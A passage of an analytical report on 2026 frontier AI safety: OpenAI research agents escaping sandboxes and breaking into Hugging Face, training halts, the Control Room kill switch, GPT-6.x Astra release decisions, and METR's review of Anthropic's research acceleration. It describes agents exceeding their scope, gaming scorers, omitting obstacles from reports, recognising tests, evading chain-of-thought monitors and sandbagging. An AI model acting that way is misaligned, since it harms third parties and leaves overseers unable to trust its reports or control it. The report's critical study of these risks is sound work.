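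The designation therefore did not stop anything by itself. OpenAI had restarted its largest run four days earlier and began releasing Astra two days later. This is not necessarily a fault, because the provisional finding had already triggered the restrictions, and it is sensible to apply them before the tests are finished. But the Critical rule has never held back a model that OpenAI considered ready.

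OpenAI's case for release included a test modelled on the July breach. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym exercises and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI had dealt with the behaviour it knew about, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of failure.

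OpenAI also had a commercial reason to settle the question quickly. It regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026), and its cybersecurity customers were the ones who most wanted the capabilities it was restricting.

### The escape of 20 September

On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, another research model got out of its training environment. It used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and reached an outside company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The damage was trivial compared with July's, but OpenAI responded more broadly, stopping reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days.

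During the halt, OpenAI had teams of agents, powered by its best cybersecurity models, try to break out of its research environments. It had cut most of the environments' internet connections after July but kept some for services such as logging and authentication. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of those services, and they also escaped from the virtual machines that isolate one job from another. But the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as finding that no route to the internet was easy to exploit while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI fixed the problems the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October.

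These results reflect badly on the August restart. OpenAI said in August that it was hardening and attacking its own research environments, but a more intensive search a month later found holes nearly everywhere. Either the first round was too small or OpenAI was in too much of a hurry to finish it. An outside check before 28 August might have found some of the same weaknesses. OpenAI did learn from this. According to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), it now includes large-scale attacks of this sort in the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed.

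### What the outside reviewers found

On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, published a 91-page review of the July breach. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

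In July, OpenAI described the agents as fixated on obtaining test solutions. In a later analysis, it agreed that most of them already had the right answer but thought the scorer would also check how they had found it. They were wrong about the scorer, and the attack gained them nothing. Hiding the answers better would not have stopped them. OpenAI is now training models to report that an exercise is broken or to stop when they cannot solve it, which addresses something closer to the cause.

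Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the two groups to review only the events of 7 to 13 July. This excluded the sightings in May, the decision of 27 June and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own research cluster on 19 July. The reviewers could therefore establish how the agents behaved, but not whether the people in charge had acted reasonably in the preceding weeks. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the missed warnings, but it is the public's only source on them.

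On 22 October, METR and Redwood also reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems that they had carried out earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses, one of which could have allowed agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then, OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In late July, it had described "a small number of cases" in which its models used exposed login details on other services.

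### New controls on training and research

OpenAI's frontier models now train without internet access, so they practise browsing and searching in an "offline world" of saved web pages. The restriction also covers most evaluation, but not internal deployment. OpenAI says it will keep the restriction until its safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company has not said what improvements that would take.

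OpenAI already monitored its models widely before July, but it concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, such as internal coding agents and frontier training runs. It did not monitor the reasoning of the agents in the ExploitGym tests. Since August it has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and by November it had extended this to all internal deployments with tool use. The monitoring relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, which researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found does not always reflect the model's real aims (Fortune, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions there.

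On 9 November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop any job using a model in its research infrastructure. Each job receives an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room withdraws permission and the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every request is refused. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) adds that OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job that involves agents.

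Control Room fixes a weakness, because OpenAI has many research jobs that change often, and it could not rely on each one to shut itself down properly. But stopping was never the slowest step, since the 35 seconds add only about 1% to the hour that an agent might keep running under OpenAI's targets for raising and checking alerts. On 27 June the delay came from a person who saw no need to stop, so a faster switch would not have helped. Cutting off the model also does not undo what it has already started, and the surrounding program can keep running. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published an independent test of the system or said how often it has used the system.

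During the August pause, OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, but did not say how many or for how long. It has reserved "substantial compute" for continuous attacks on its own defences, without saying how much.

### Anthropic's halts in the same summer

Anthropic also reviewed 141,000 of its evaluation runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 14 August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Then, in a post of 31 August, it said that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. This pause applied only to particular kinds of training task, whereas OpenAI's covered all reinforcement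 learning on its latest models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described a reversal of the two companies' usual roles. The contrast was smaller than it looked that week, since both had stopped some of their riskiest work, but OpenAI stopped more of it and explained itself sooner.

### Whether the framework worked

Altman presented the August halts as OpenAI keeping its word, writing that it had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment. The restrictions on Astra support him. OpenAI imposed them because of a test result, not an accident, while the result was still uncertain, and its Preparedness Framework required them, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. The September halt also counts in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI stopped its most valuable research for 11 days after a small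 escape that caused no serious harm, and in the same month it decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

The two-week pause fits this account badly. The wording of OpenAI's 18 August announcement implies that the pause was already over, in which case it began by 4 August at the latest, before the company had reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI says the pause came after the Hugging Face incident and served to harden its training systems. The framework had not led OpenAI to stop the agents in late May, when an internal team saw one reach the internet, or on 27 June, when responders traced suspicious activity inside the research environment to an ExploitGym run. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs on 19 July because of an alert about its own systems, but the wider halts followed only after it learned on 20 July that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. The agents had also escaped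 from one of the tests that the framework relies on to measure danger, and in August OpenAI conceded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework."

Publicity may have influenced OpenAI's decision to pause as much as the harm did. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, and Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI could not delay disclosure because its victim, Hugging Face, had already gone public. Customers and officials then wanted to know what OpenAI had changed, as did California's attorney general, who eventually sued. Nobody can say whether OpenAI would have paused for two weeks if Hugging Face had noticed nothing, but its decision to let the agents run on 27 June gives some reason to doubt it.

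The most plausible account is that the framework slowed Astra, while the breach caused the wider pause and made OpenAI readier to stop training. In June, on-call staff traced suspicious activity to a run but let it continue. By September, a minor escape was enough to stop training. That is an improvement, but it took a break-in at another company to bring it about, and OpenAI still decides for itself when a halt is over.

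## GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, GPT-6.2 Astra released

On 28 September 2026, during the halt after its latest sandbox escape, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Fifty days later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model it has sold with a High rating for AI self-improvement. Of the public cases, this is the closest to a developer releasing a research agent before understanding it.

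### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it did too much without asking and then described its work inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished, but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users what it had done, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI cancels new AI model launch last minute over safety concerns*. In some tests, the model continued without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor.

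The improvement and the faults may have the same origin. Reinforcement learning rewards an agent for finishing, so the agent learns to treat whatever is in its way as a problem to solve. For example, an agent might need figures from a database but have no password for it. A lazy agent would give up and a well-behaved one would ask for access, but one trained too hard to finish would look for a colleague's password. If the grader reads only the final summary, training doesn't teach the agent to mention where it got the figures. Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

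Jain publicly explained the decision but did not say who had made it. In November OpenAI wrote only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review such decisions and that the foundation's safety committee may oversee them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a committee blocked the release of GPT-6.1 Astra or managers never proposed it.

Customers did not get the GPT-6.1 Astra upgrade, but OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra and began selling the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol. On 29 September, it added a section to GPT-6 Astra's system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on that model. If GPT-6.2 Astra counts as the replacement, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to launch GPT-6.1 Astra.

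Digital Trends reports that OpenAI also planned to find the cause of the withheld model's faults while refining the underlying model. Jain said OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. A lower bar for internal use would be hard to justify for this fault, because a researcher who gets a false account of an experiment may design the next experiment around it. A customer who gets a false account of how an agent built a spreadsheet can at least check the spreadsheet.

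### The High rating and what it required

To be rated High for self-improvement, a model must help every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, measured against the 2024 baseline. In July, none of the GPT-5.6 models reached that level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached it in November, but the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol did not. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its first "externally released" model at High, so an unreleased model, perhaps GPT-6.1 Astra, may have reached that level earlier.

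OpenAI used five tests, whose descriptions thezvi quotes from the system card. Two come at an initial stage:

- The model reads the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments and has to identify what went wrong.
- It writes a small program that performs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version, with the same output.

The other three come at a second stage:

- It tries to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy.
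- It tries to improve an already trained model at a specified task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power.
- It trains a model on data from a machine-learning competition, and OpenAI scores the predictions on examples it has held back.

thezvi calls the gain in training the small language model "a huge jump".

These tests measure parts of a research engineer's job, while the threshold concerns how much an assistant would help a whole research staff. If writing and debugging code takes 40% of a researcher's time and an agent makes that part ten times faster, the whole job goes only about 1.6 times faster, because the other 60% is no faster. OpenAI therefore needs both judgement and scores to decide whether a model has reached High. thezvi thinks the tests are good enough when combined with experience of using the model internally, and he gives OpenAI credit for admitting the result.

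The rating itself required only security controls, which make the model harder to steal but do nothing about a customer who uses it to build a more capable AI without safeguards. OpenAI went well beyond this minimum, but it had other reasons to do so, since GPT-6.2 Astra is also rated Critical in cybersecurity and the July breach had already forced changes. The main protections were these:

- Before allowing wider internal use in Codex, its programming tool, OpenAI tested the model's behaviour, isolated its research environments better and built Control Room, its central system for stopping jobs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).
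- OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour.
- It made the model refuse more high-risk cybersecurity requests, and reserved a version with fewer refusals for a small, separately approved group.
- It strengthened its protection against unauthorised distillation.

Under internal rules dating from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI encrypted saved versions of its models, required them to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, and restricted access for an initial period.

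In the system card, OpenAI describes two ways a research agent could cause severe harm. It could obtain login details or model weights and operate without authorisation, a risk that isolation and security controls address directly. It could also corrupt research that later decisions depend on, for example by producing unsuitable training data or adding a vulnerability to research software. The second risk is harder to guard against because the agent needs access to the research to do its job.

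### How GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment in work as an agent | About half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests |
| Leaving known obstacles out of reports | Basis for comparison | More likely |
| Evaluation awareness | Present in 41.1% of Apollo Research's samples at high effort | More signs of it |
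| Monitoring of its reasoning | Less reliable than for GPT-5.6 Sol | Less reliable again in some tests |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Considerably better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Worse in early tests, after which OpenAI adjusted its refusals |
| Exploiting recently disclosed browser flaws | 31.5% of attempts | 53.5% of attempts |

The figure of half as many flags comes from a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, as described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The test was good in that its tasks were numerous and resembled real work. But GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. If the flags depended on that reasoning, they may have fallen partly because the monitors had less evidence to work from, and the count alone is not enough to distinguish this from better behaviour.

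GPT-6.2 Astra left obstacles out of its reports. This is its most awkward result, because GPT-6.1 Astra had failed partly on how it reported its work. OpenAI gives the behaviour its own heading in the system card, "Blocker Deception". Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compare two training methods on five datasets, and one dataset will not load. The agent could give accurate numbers and report that the new method performed better, without mentioning that it tested only four datasets.

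A small increase in such omissions can matter a lot when research builds on earlier research. If a decision depends on 20 reports and each has a 1% chance of omitting something important, the chance that at least one does is 18%. At 2% per report, it is 33%. According to Infobae, OpenAI said it was investigating why the models leave obstacles out, so it released them before it had an explanation.

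Greater evaluation awareness makes the similar alignment scores less reassuring. Forkast reports that Apollo Research measured evaluation awareness at 41.1% in GPT-6 Astra. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and alignment to become harder with each model.

Chain-of-thought monitoring became less reliable in two successive Astra models. One measure is controllability, which is how often a model successfully alters its reasoning text when instructed to. Higher controllability makes that text less reliable as evidence. According to Forkast, controllability was 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

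When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it argued that the worrying results came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors, and that it had seen no sign of the model hiding coded reasoning in innocent text. These points are fair, because a model that can evade monitoring isn't necessarily inclined to. But monitors are meant for cases where a model is so inclined, and OpenAI itself concluded that it needs ways of checking alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning. thezvi thinks monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but expects the reasoning to lose most of its value soon.

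### What outside testers found

The UK's AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack third parties outside the scope of its task. It gave the model cybersecurity tasks in simulated environments isolated from real systems and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others will install. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. GPT-5.5 completed none in a smaller set of tests.

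A completed attack requires both a willingness to attack and the skill to succeed. If two models each attempted attacks in half their runs, but one succeeded in 60% of its attempts and the other in 12%, they would complete attacks in 30% and 6% of runs. Greater skill alone could therefore account for the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI found that GPT-6 Astra often recognised in its reasoning the limits of its task and went beyond them anyway. When AISI told the model that anything not listed was out of scope, it did this substantially less often.

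AISI's results appear to conflict with OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In the test that OpenAI modelled on the July breach, GPT-6 Astra never attacked the surrounding systems. Both results can be right, since a model may learn to avoid one kind of overreach without learning the general rule. An ordinary customer request, which doesn't list everything that is allowed, is closer to the conditions in which AISI saw the most attacks. OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra throughout the weeks in which it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its scope.

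Outsiders disagreed about how much GPT-6.2 Astra had improved. In OpenAI's test of recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, which runs web pages' code, the model's success rate rose by 22 percentage points. AISI placed the model at the frontier for cybersecurity, but the security firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi. Irregular saw the model find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, but it still solved none of the 15 hardest challenges. In biology, OpenAI's tests showed little change, while Sequitur Research found large improvements. Two leading experts considered the model weak overall at thinking up biological threats.

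These disagreements weaken any claim about what the model cannot do. They could come from differences in test design or from the sandbagging that thezvi suspects.

### The argument for releasing it

The system card and OpenAI's posts of 17 and 18 November contain the parts of an argument for release, arranged below as a chain of reasoning.

| Premise | What it rests on | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
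| The model can speed up AI research but cannot fully automate it | Tests and judgement | The tests cover only parts of the job, and the model might underperform |
| It behaves about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which customers already use | Tests | It shows more signs of recognising tests |
| OpenAI can tolerate more omitted obstacles while it looks for the cause | Judgement | People supervise agents largely through their reports |
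| Monitors will notice if it misbehaves | Safeguards, partly tested | Its reasoning is a less reliable guide than before |
| OpenAI can stop it before it does serious harm | Safeguards, partly tested | Corrupted research may look like ordinary work |
| Customers cannot easily obtain dangerous help | Safeguards and tests | Its resistance to jailbreaks was worse at first |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Judgement | OpenAI decides what is acceptable |

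OpenAI has become much better at stopping a model. In the escape of 20 September, its monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the training run stopped, according to Mint. Control Room can now stop a job almost as soon as someone gives the order. To limit misuse by customers, OpenAI accepted a commercial cost and made GPT-6.2 Astra less useful than GPT-6 Astra, even for permitted cybersecurity work.

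The argument is weaker where alignment and monitoring have to support each other. OpenAI describes its approach as defence in depth, in which other layers should limit the harm if one fails. If the model does something seriously wrong in one task out of 1,000 and the monitors miss one in 20 of those cases, one task in 20,000 ends in undetected harm, provided the two failures are independent. But they may not be, because a model that misbehaves deliberately is also the most likely to hide it. If the monitors miss half of those cases, the figure rises to one task in 2,000. Evidence that a model recognises tests and can evade monitors is a reason to expect the higher rate.

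Comparing the model with GPT-6 Astra can hide a gradual decline across releases. A developer can argue at each release that the new model adds little risk because customers already have one that behaves about as well. If each model omitted obstacles 10% more often than the last, the rate would be 61% higher after five releases, although no single increase looked large. The new model is also more capable, so the same fault can do more damage.

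### Did it meet the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed?

GPT-6.2 Astra is probably better than the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra at staying within its authorised scope, if OpenAI's tests are sound. OpenAI had said that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its permissions and was more deceptive than its predecessor. It says GPT-6.2 Astra performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those that measure work as an agent.

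On honest reporting, however, GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra in the published comparison, because it was more likely to leave out obstacles. If the standard was to be no worse than the model already on sale, it failed. It could still have passed if OpenAI allowed a certain rate of omissions, or weighed a small decline in reporting against better results elsewhere. But Jain's public explanation of the September decision gave no failure rate and no limit. OpenAI's safety summary and launch announcement compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, not with the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so they cannot show whether it met the standard on reporting.

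OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the same tests, along with the level it required. The tests would still need some care, because a developer that repairs a model after a failed test may teach it to pass that test without removing the wider fault. OpenAI has recognised this problem, and in September it clarified which of GPT-6 Astra's alignment tests it had built after training. A new test by an outsider who knew why GPT-6.1 Astra had failed would be better evidence than a repeat of the old one.

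On 23 November, six days after the first release, OpenAI introduced a version of GPT-6.2 for ordinary conversation in ChatGPT, available to paying subscribers and business customers. This version is also rated High for self-improvement, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*.

### What the timing proves

GPT-6.2 Astra came out two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and Bloomberg noted the timing. OpenAI was still raising money privately. In its announcement, OpenAI claimed that the model scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI also priced the model 20% below GPT-6 Astra.

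OpenAI plainly had a motive to release the model that week, but the date is poor evidence that it acted on that motive. OpenAI launched models or agent products at least seven times between 3 September and 23 November. If it had chosen those dates at random, the chance of a launch within two days of Anthropic's first day of trading would have been more than one in three. OpenAI had also planned an October upgrade to Astra before Anthropic's public filing of 26 October, and a November release is roughly consistent with a delay to that plan. The funding round explains the choice of date even less, because such rounds last for weeks.

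Some of the pressure on OpenAI in September was against a release. The news about GPT-6.1 Astra came the day before the company's developer conference, when a new flagship would have been welcome. But OpenAI was about to apologise to Australia because its models had accessed four government websites without authorisation, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to bar it from developing new models without further safeguards, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). That week, releasing a model known to exceed its permissions would have been commercially as well as technically reckless.

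The unfinished investigation into omitted obstacles is better evidence of haste than the timing of the release. OpenAI knew that a similar fault had contributed to its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, yet it released GPT-6.2 Astra with this known fault still unexplained. It may have judged the fault too minor to justify waiting. Internal records of when OpenAI set the launch date and whether its testers had asked for more time would show how much the deadline influenced that judgement.

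## Research agents at work inside the laboratories

A developer's own researchers have usually been using a research agent for a while before the company decides whether to release it, and that use may be worth more to the company than sales. Suppose a company needs twelve months to build its next model, and a new agent lets its researchers work a third faster. They finish in nine months and then have a better agent for building the model after that. The company needs no customers to benefit in this way, and it often makes no public announcement.

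Laboratories are therefore probably more tempted to deploy models internally than to release them, and outsiders see much less of internal deployment. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and had not released them by early November, when an outside review disclosed their codenames, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave AI's growing ability to build the next generation as his first reason for wanting the industry to slow down. He wrote that this ability was the main reason AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer.

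### Measuring the agents' share of the work

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration* (2026) the company defines this as a system that performs well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

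The definition leaves out much of what makes research hard, because someone has to specify the task before the intern can start. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how long the interventions took, since an agent that needs ten minutes of help on a six-hour task still saves most of a working day.

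Anthropic rates how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work from end to end while people supervise. The share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so errors in Claude's judgement could affect these figures. The share also doesn't measure how much Claude contributes to the results. Claude might lead the most routine quarter of the research and contribute little to the important ideas, or it might considerably speed up the research it doesn't lead.

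In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. By October, staff using the company's best internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. METR, which conducted the outside review, treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

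Even if the staff were right about the twelvefold gain, the company's research would speed up by less than that, because some of the work, such as waiting for an experiment to finish on the company's chips, takes as long as before. If the gain applied to 55% of the work that determines the pace of research, research overall would go about twice as fast.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models.

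METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, as thezvi quotes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

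Including unreleased models raises this estimate a lot. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that were still internal. thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise did not change. Anyone who judges the speed of AI progress from released products may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

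The philosopher Toby Ord objected that even the full set of scores allows a reading of this kind. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain, and allowing for that gain reduces the rate to only about 1.4 times the old one, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers in the analysis. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations for METR's result. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, so that part of the apparent acceleration was catching up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

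The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. This is a fair reply, but readers have to trust evidence they cannot see. Unlike Ord, METR had access to figures on training compute, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. That is a reason to give its judgement more weight than the published scores alone would justify.

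METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October. The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours, which fits that guess. Researchers mostly described the models as assistants. One told METR that the team found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". But METR thought other causes had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, and it could not cleanly separate their effects from AI's.

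The index could also overstate or understate progress, because it covers tasks that are easy to grade. Progress may have been slower on work where answers are hard to check quickly. But Rodriguez notes that mathematics scores had not started rising much faster even while AI was helping to solve famous open problems, so the benchmarks may miss some of the most important gains.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that an account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially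 sensitive and could help others go faster, which would increase the risks.

His reasoning is sound as an argument against publishing the full report, since a description of the best methods would help every competitor. But it doesn't explain why nobody in government should read it. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the report, which would give officials the evidence without making it public.

### Anthropic's own answer in August

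Anthropic's August 2026 public risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets its remaining threshold for research agents at two years of progress in one year. Less than three months later, METR published an estimate of a doubling, which appears to contradict the August report.

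Part of the conflict comes from the dates. Anthropic was writing about the models it had in mid-July, while METR's estimate is for October and includes models that finished training in between. Anthropic's statement also concerned only the speed-up caused by AI, whereas METR estimated how much faster the models were improving for any reason. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is less than a doubling. A fast year also does not prove a lasting change of pace, particularly if Ord is right about the one-off jump.

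But these differences do not fully explain the August wording. METR had access to the private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

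An estimate this rough cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2, a difference of 1.5%. Anthropic may have accurately stated its best guess, but it reported that the threshold had not been reached when the result was too close to call. METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

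The difference in baselines may make the August statement look worse. Anthropic's policy compares progress with the pace of 2018 to 2024, while METR compared it with the pace of a period that began in March 2024. If AI was already improving faster in that later period, doubling that period's pace would more than double the pace in the policy.

Anthropic has since changed its answer. Rodriguez reports that, in a later filing for the stock market listing, the company said it had crossed its threshold, judging by the current pace and what it expects of its next models, and that it was evaluating the implications. She wants it to follow through on its plans to protect against the best-resourced hackers and monitor all its AI development. Anthropic's policy leaves it considerable freedom here, since security against theft by states is now only a recommendation, and the promise to delay depends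 on its competitors' position as well as on the threshold.

Anthropic's February report argued that the risk was low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate the company's research. METR (2026) objected in May that this overlooked how much research might speed up before full automation. The autumn figures support the objection, since METR estimates that Anthropic's research pace had roughly doubled while people were still running the work.

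### What the agents still do badly

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could do research without people. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome.

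Two projects are a small sample, and the models were weaker than those Anthropic was using internally by October. The authors may also have judged work on their own questions strictly. Still, the result fits METR's account well. An agent that can do the engineering but cannot tell whether its findings are interesting or sound makes a very good assistant but does poorly as an independent scientist. McCandlish says METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

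How much faster research becomes depends on how much each new model helps to develop the next. Suppose a better model makes research 10% faster, the model it helps to build adds another 5%, the one after that 2.5%, and so on. The total gain then levels off near 20%. If each gain is as large as the one before, research keeps speeding up, and if each is larger, progress accelerates until something else limits it. That limit might be a shortage of chips for experiments, of training data, or of ideas that only people can supply.

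METR found no such limit likely to take effect within twelve months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the review, and it was not confident in the conclusion. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these risks, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and says he was seriously wrong. Shlegeris now puts the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within a year at about one in three. The published evidence mostly concerns well-specified tasks at one company over one year, so it does not support a forecast that specific.

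### What can go wrong before release

A research agent needs access to code, computing clusters and experimental results to be useful, so internal deployment gives it more opportunity to do harm than most customers would. Unreleased research models were mainly responsible for OpenAI's sandbox escapes of July and September, so no decision about release would have prevented either escape.

If agents let engineers merge eight times as much code, and the engineers spend the same number of hours reading it, each line gets an eighth of the attention. Having AI review the code will probably catch more ordinary bugs, but it may miss a flaw that the agent inserted deliberately, because a reviewer built on the same model may have the same motive or blind spot.

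AI companies can also produce whole models faster than people can examine them. Anthropic probably finished two new models during the 11 weeks METR spent studying it. METR published its assessment of the July models in November, 16 weeks after the date it applied to. The assessment was careful and useful, but by the time it came out, Anthropic's researchers had moved on to stronger agents.

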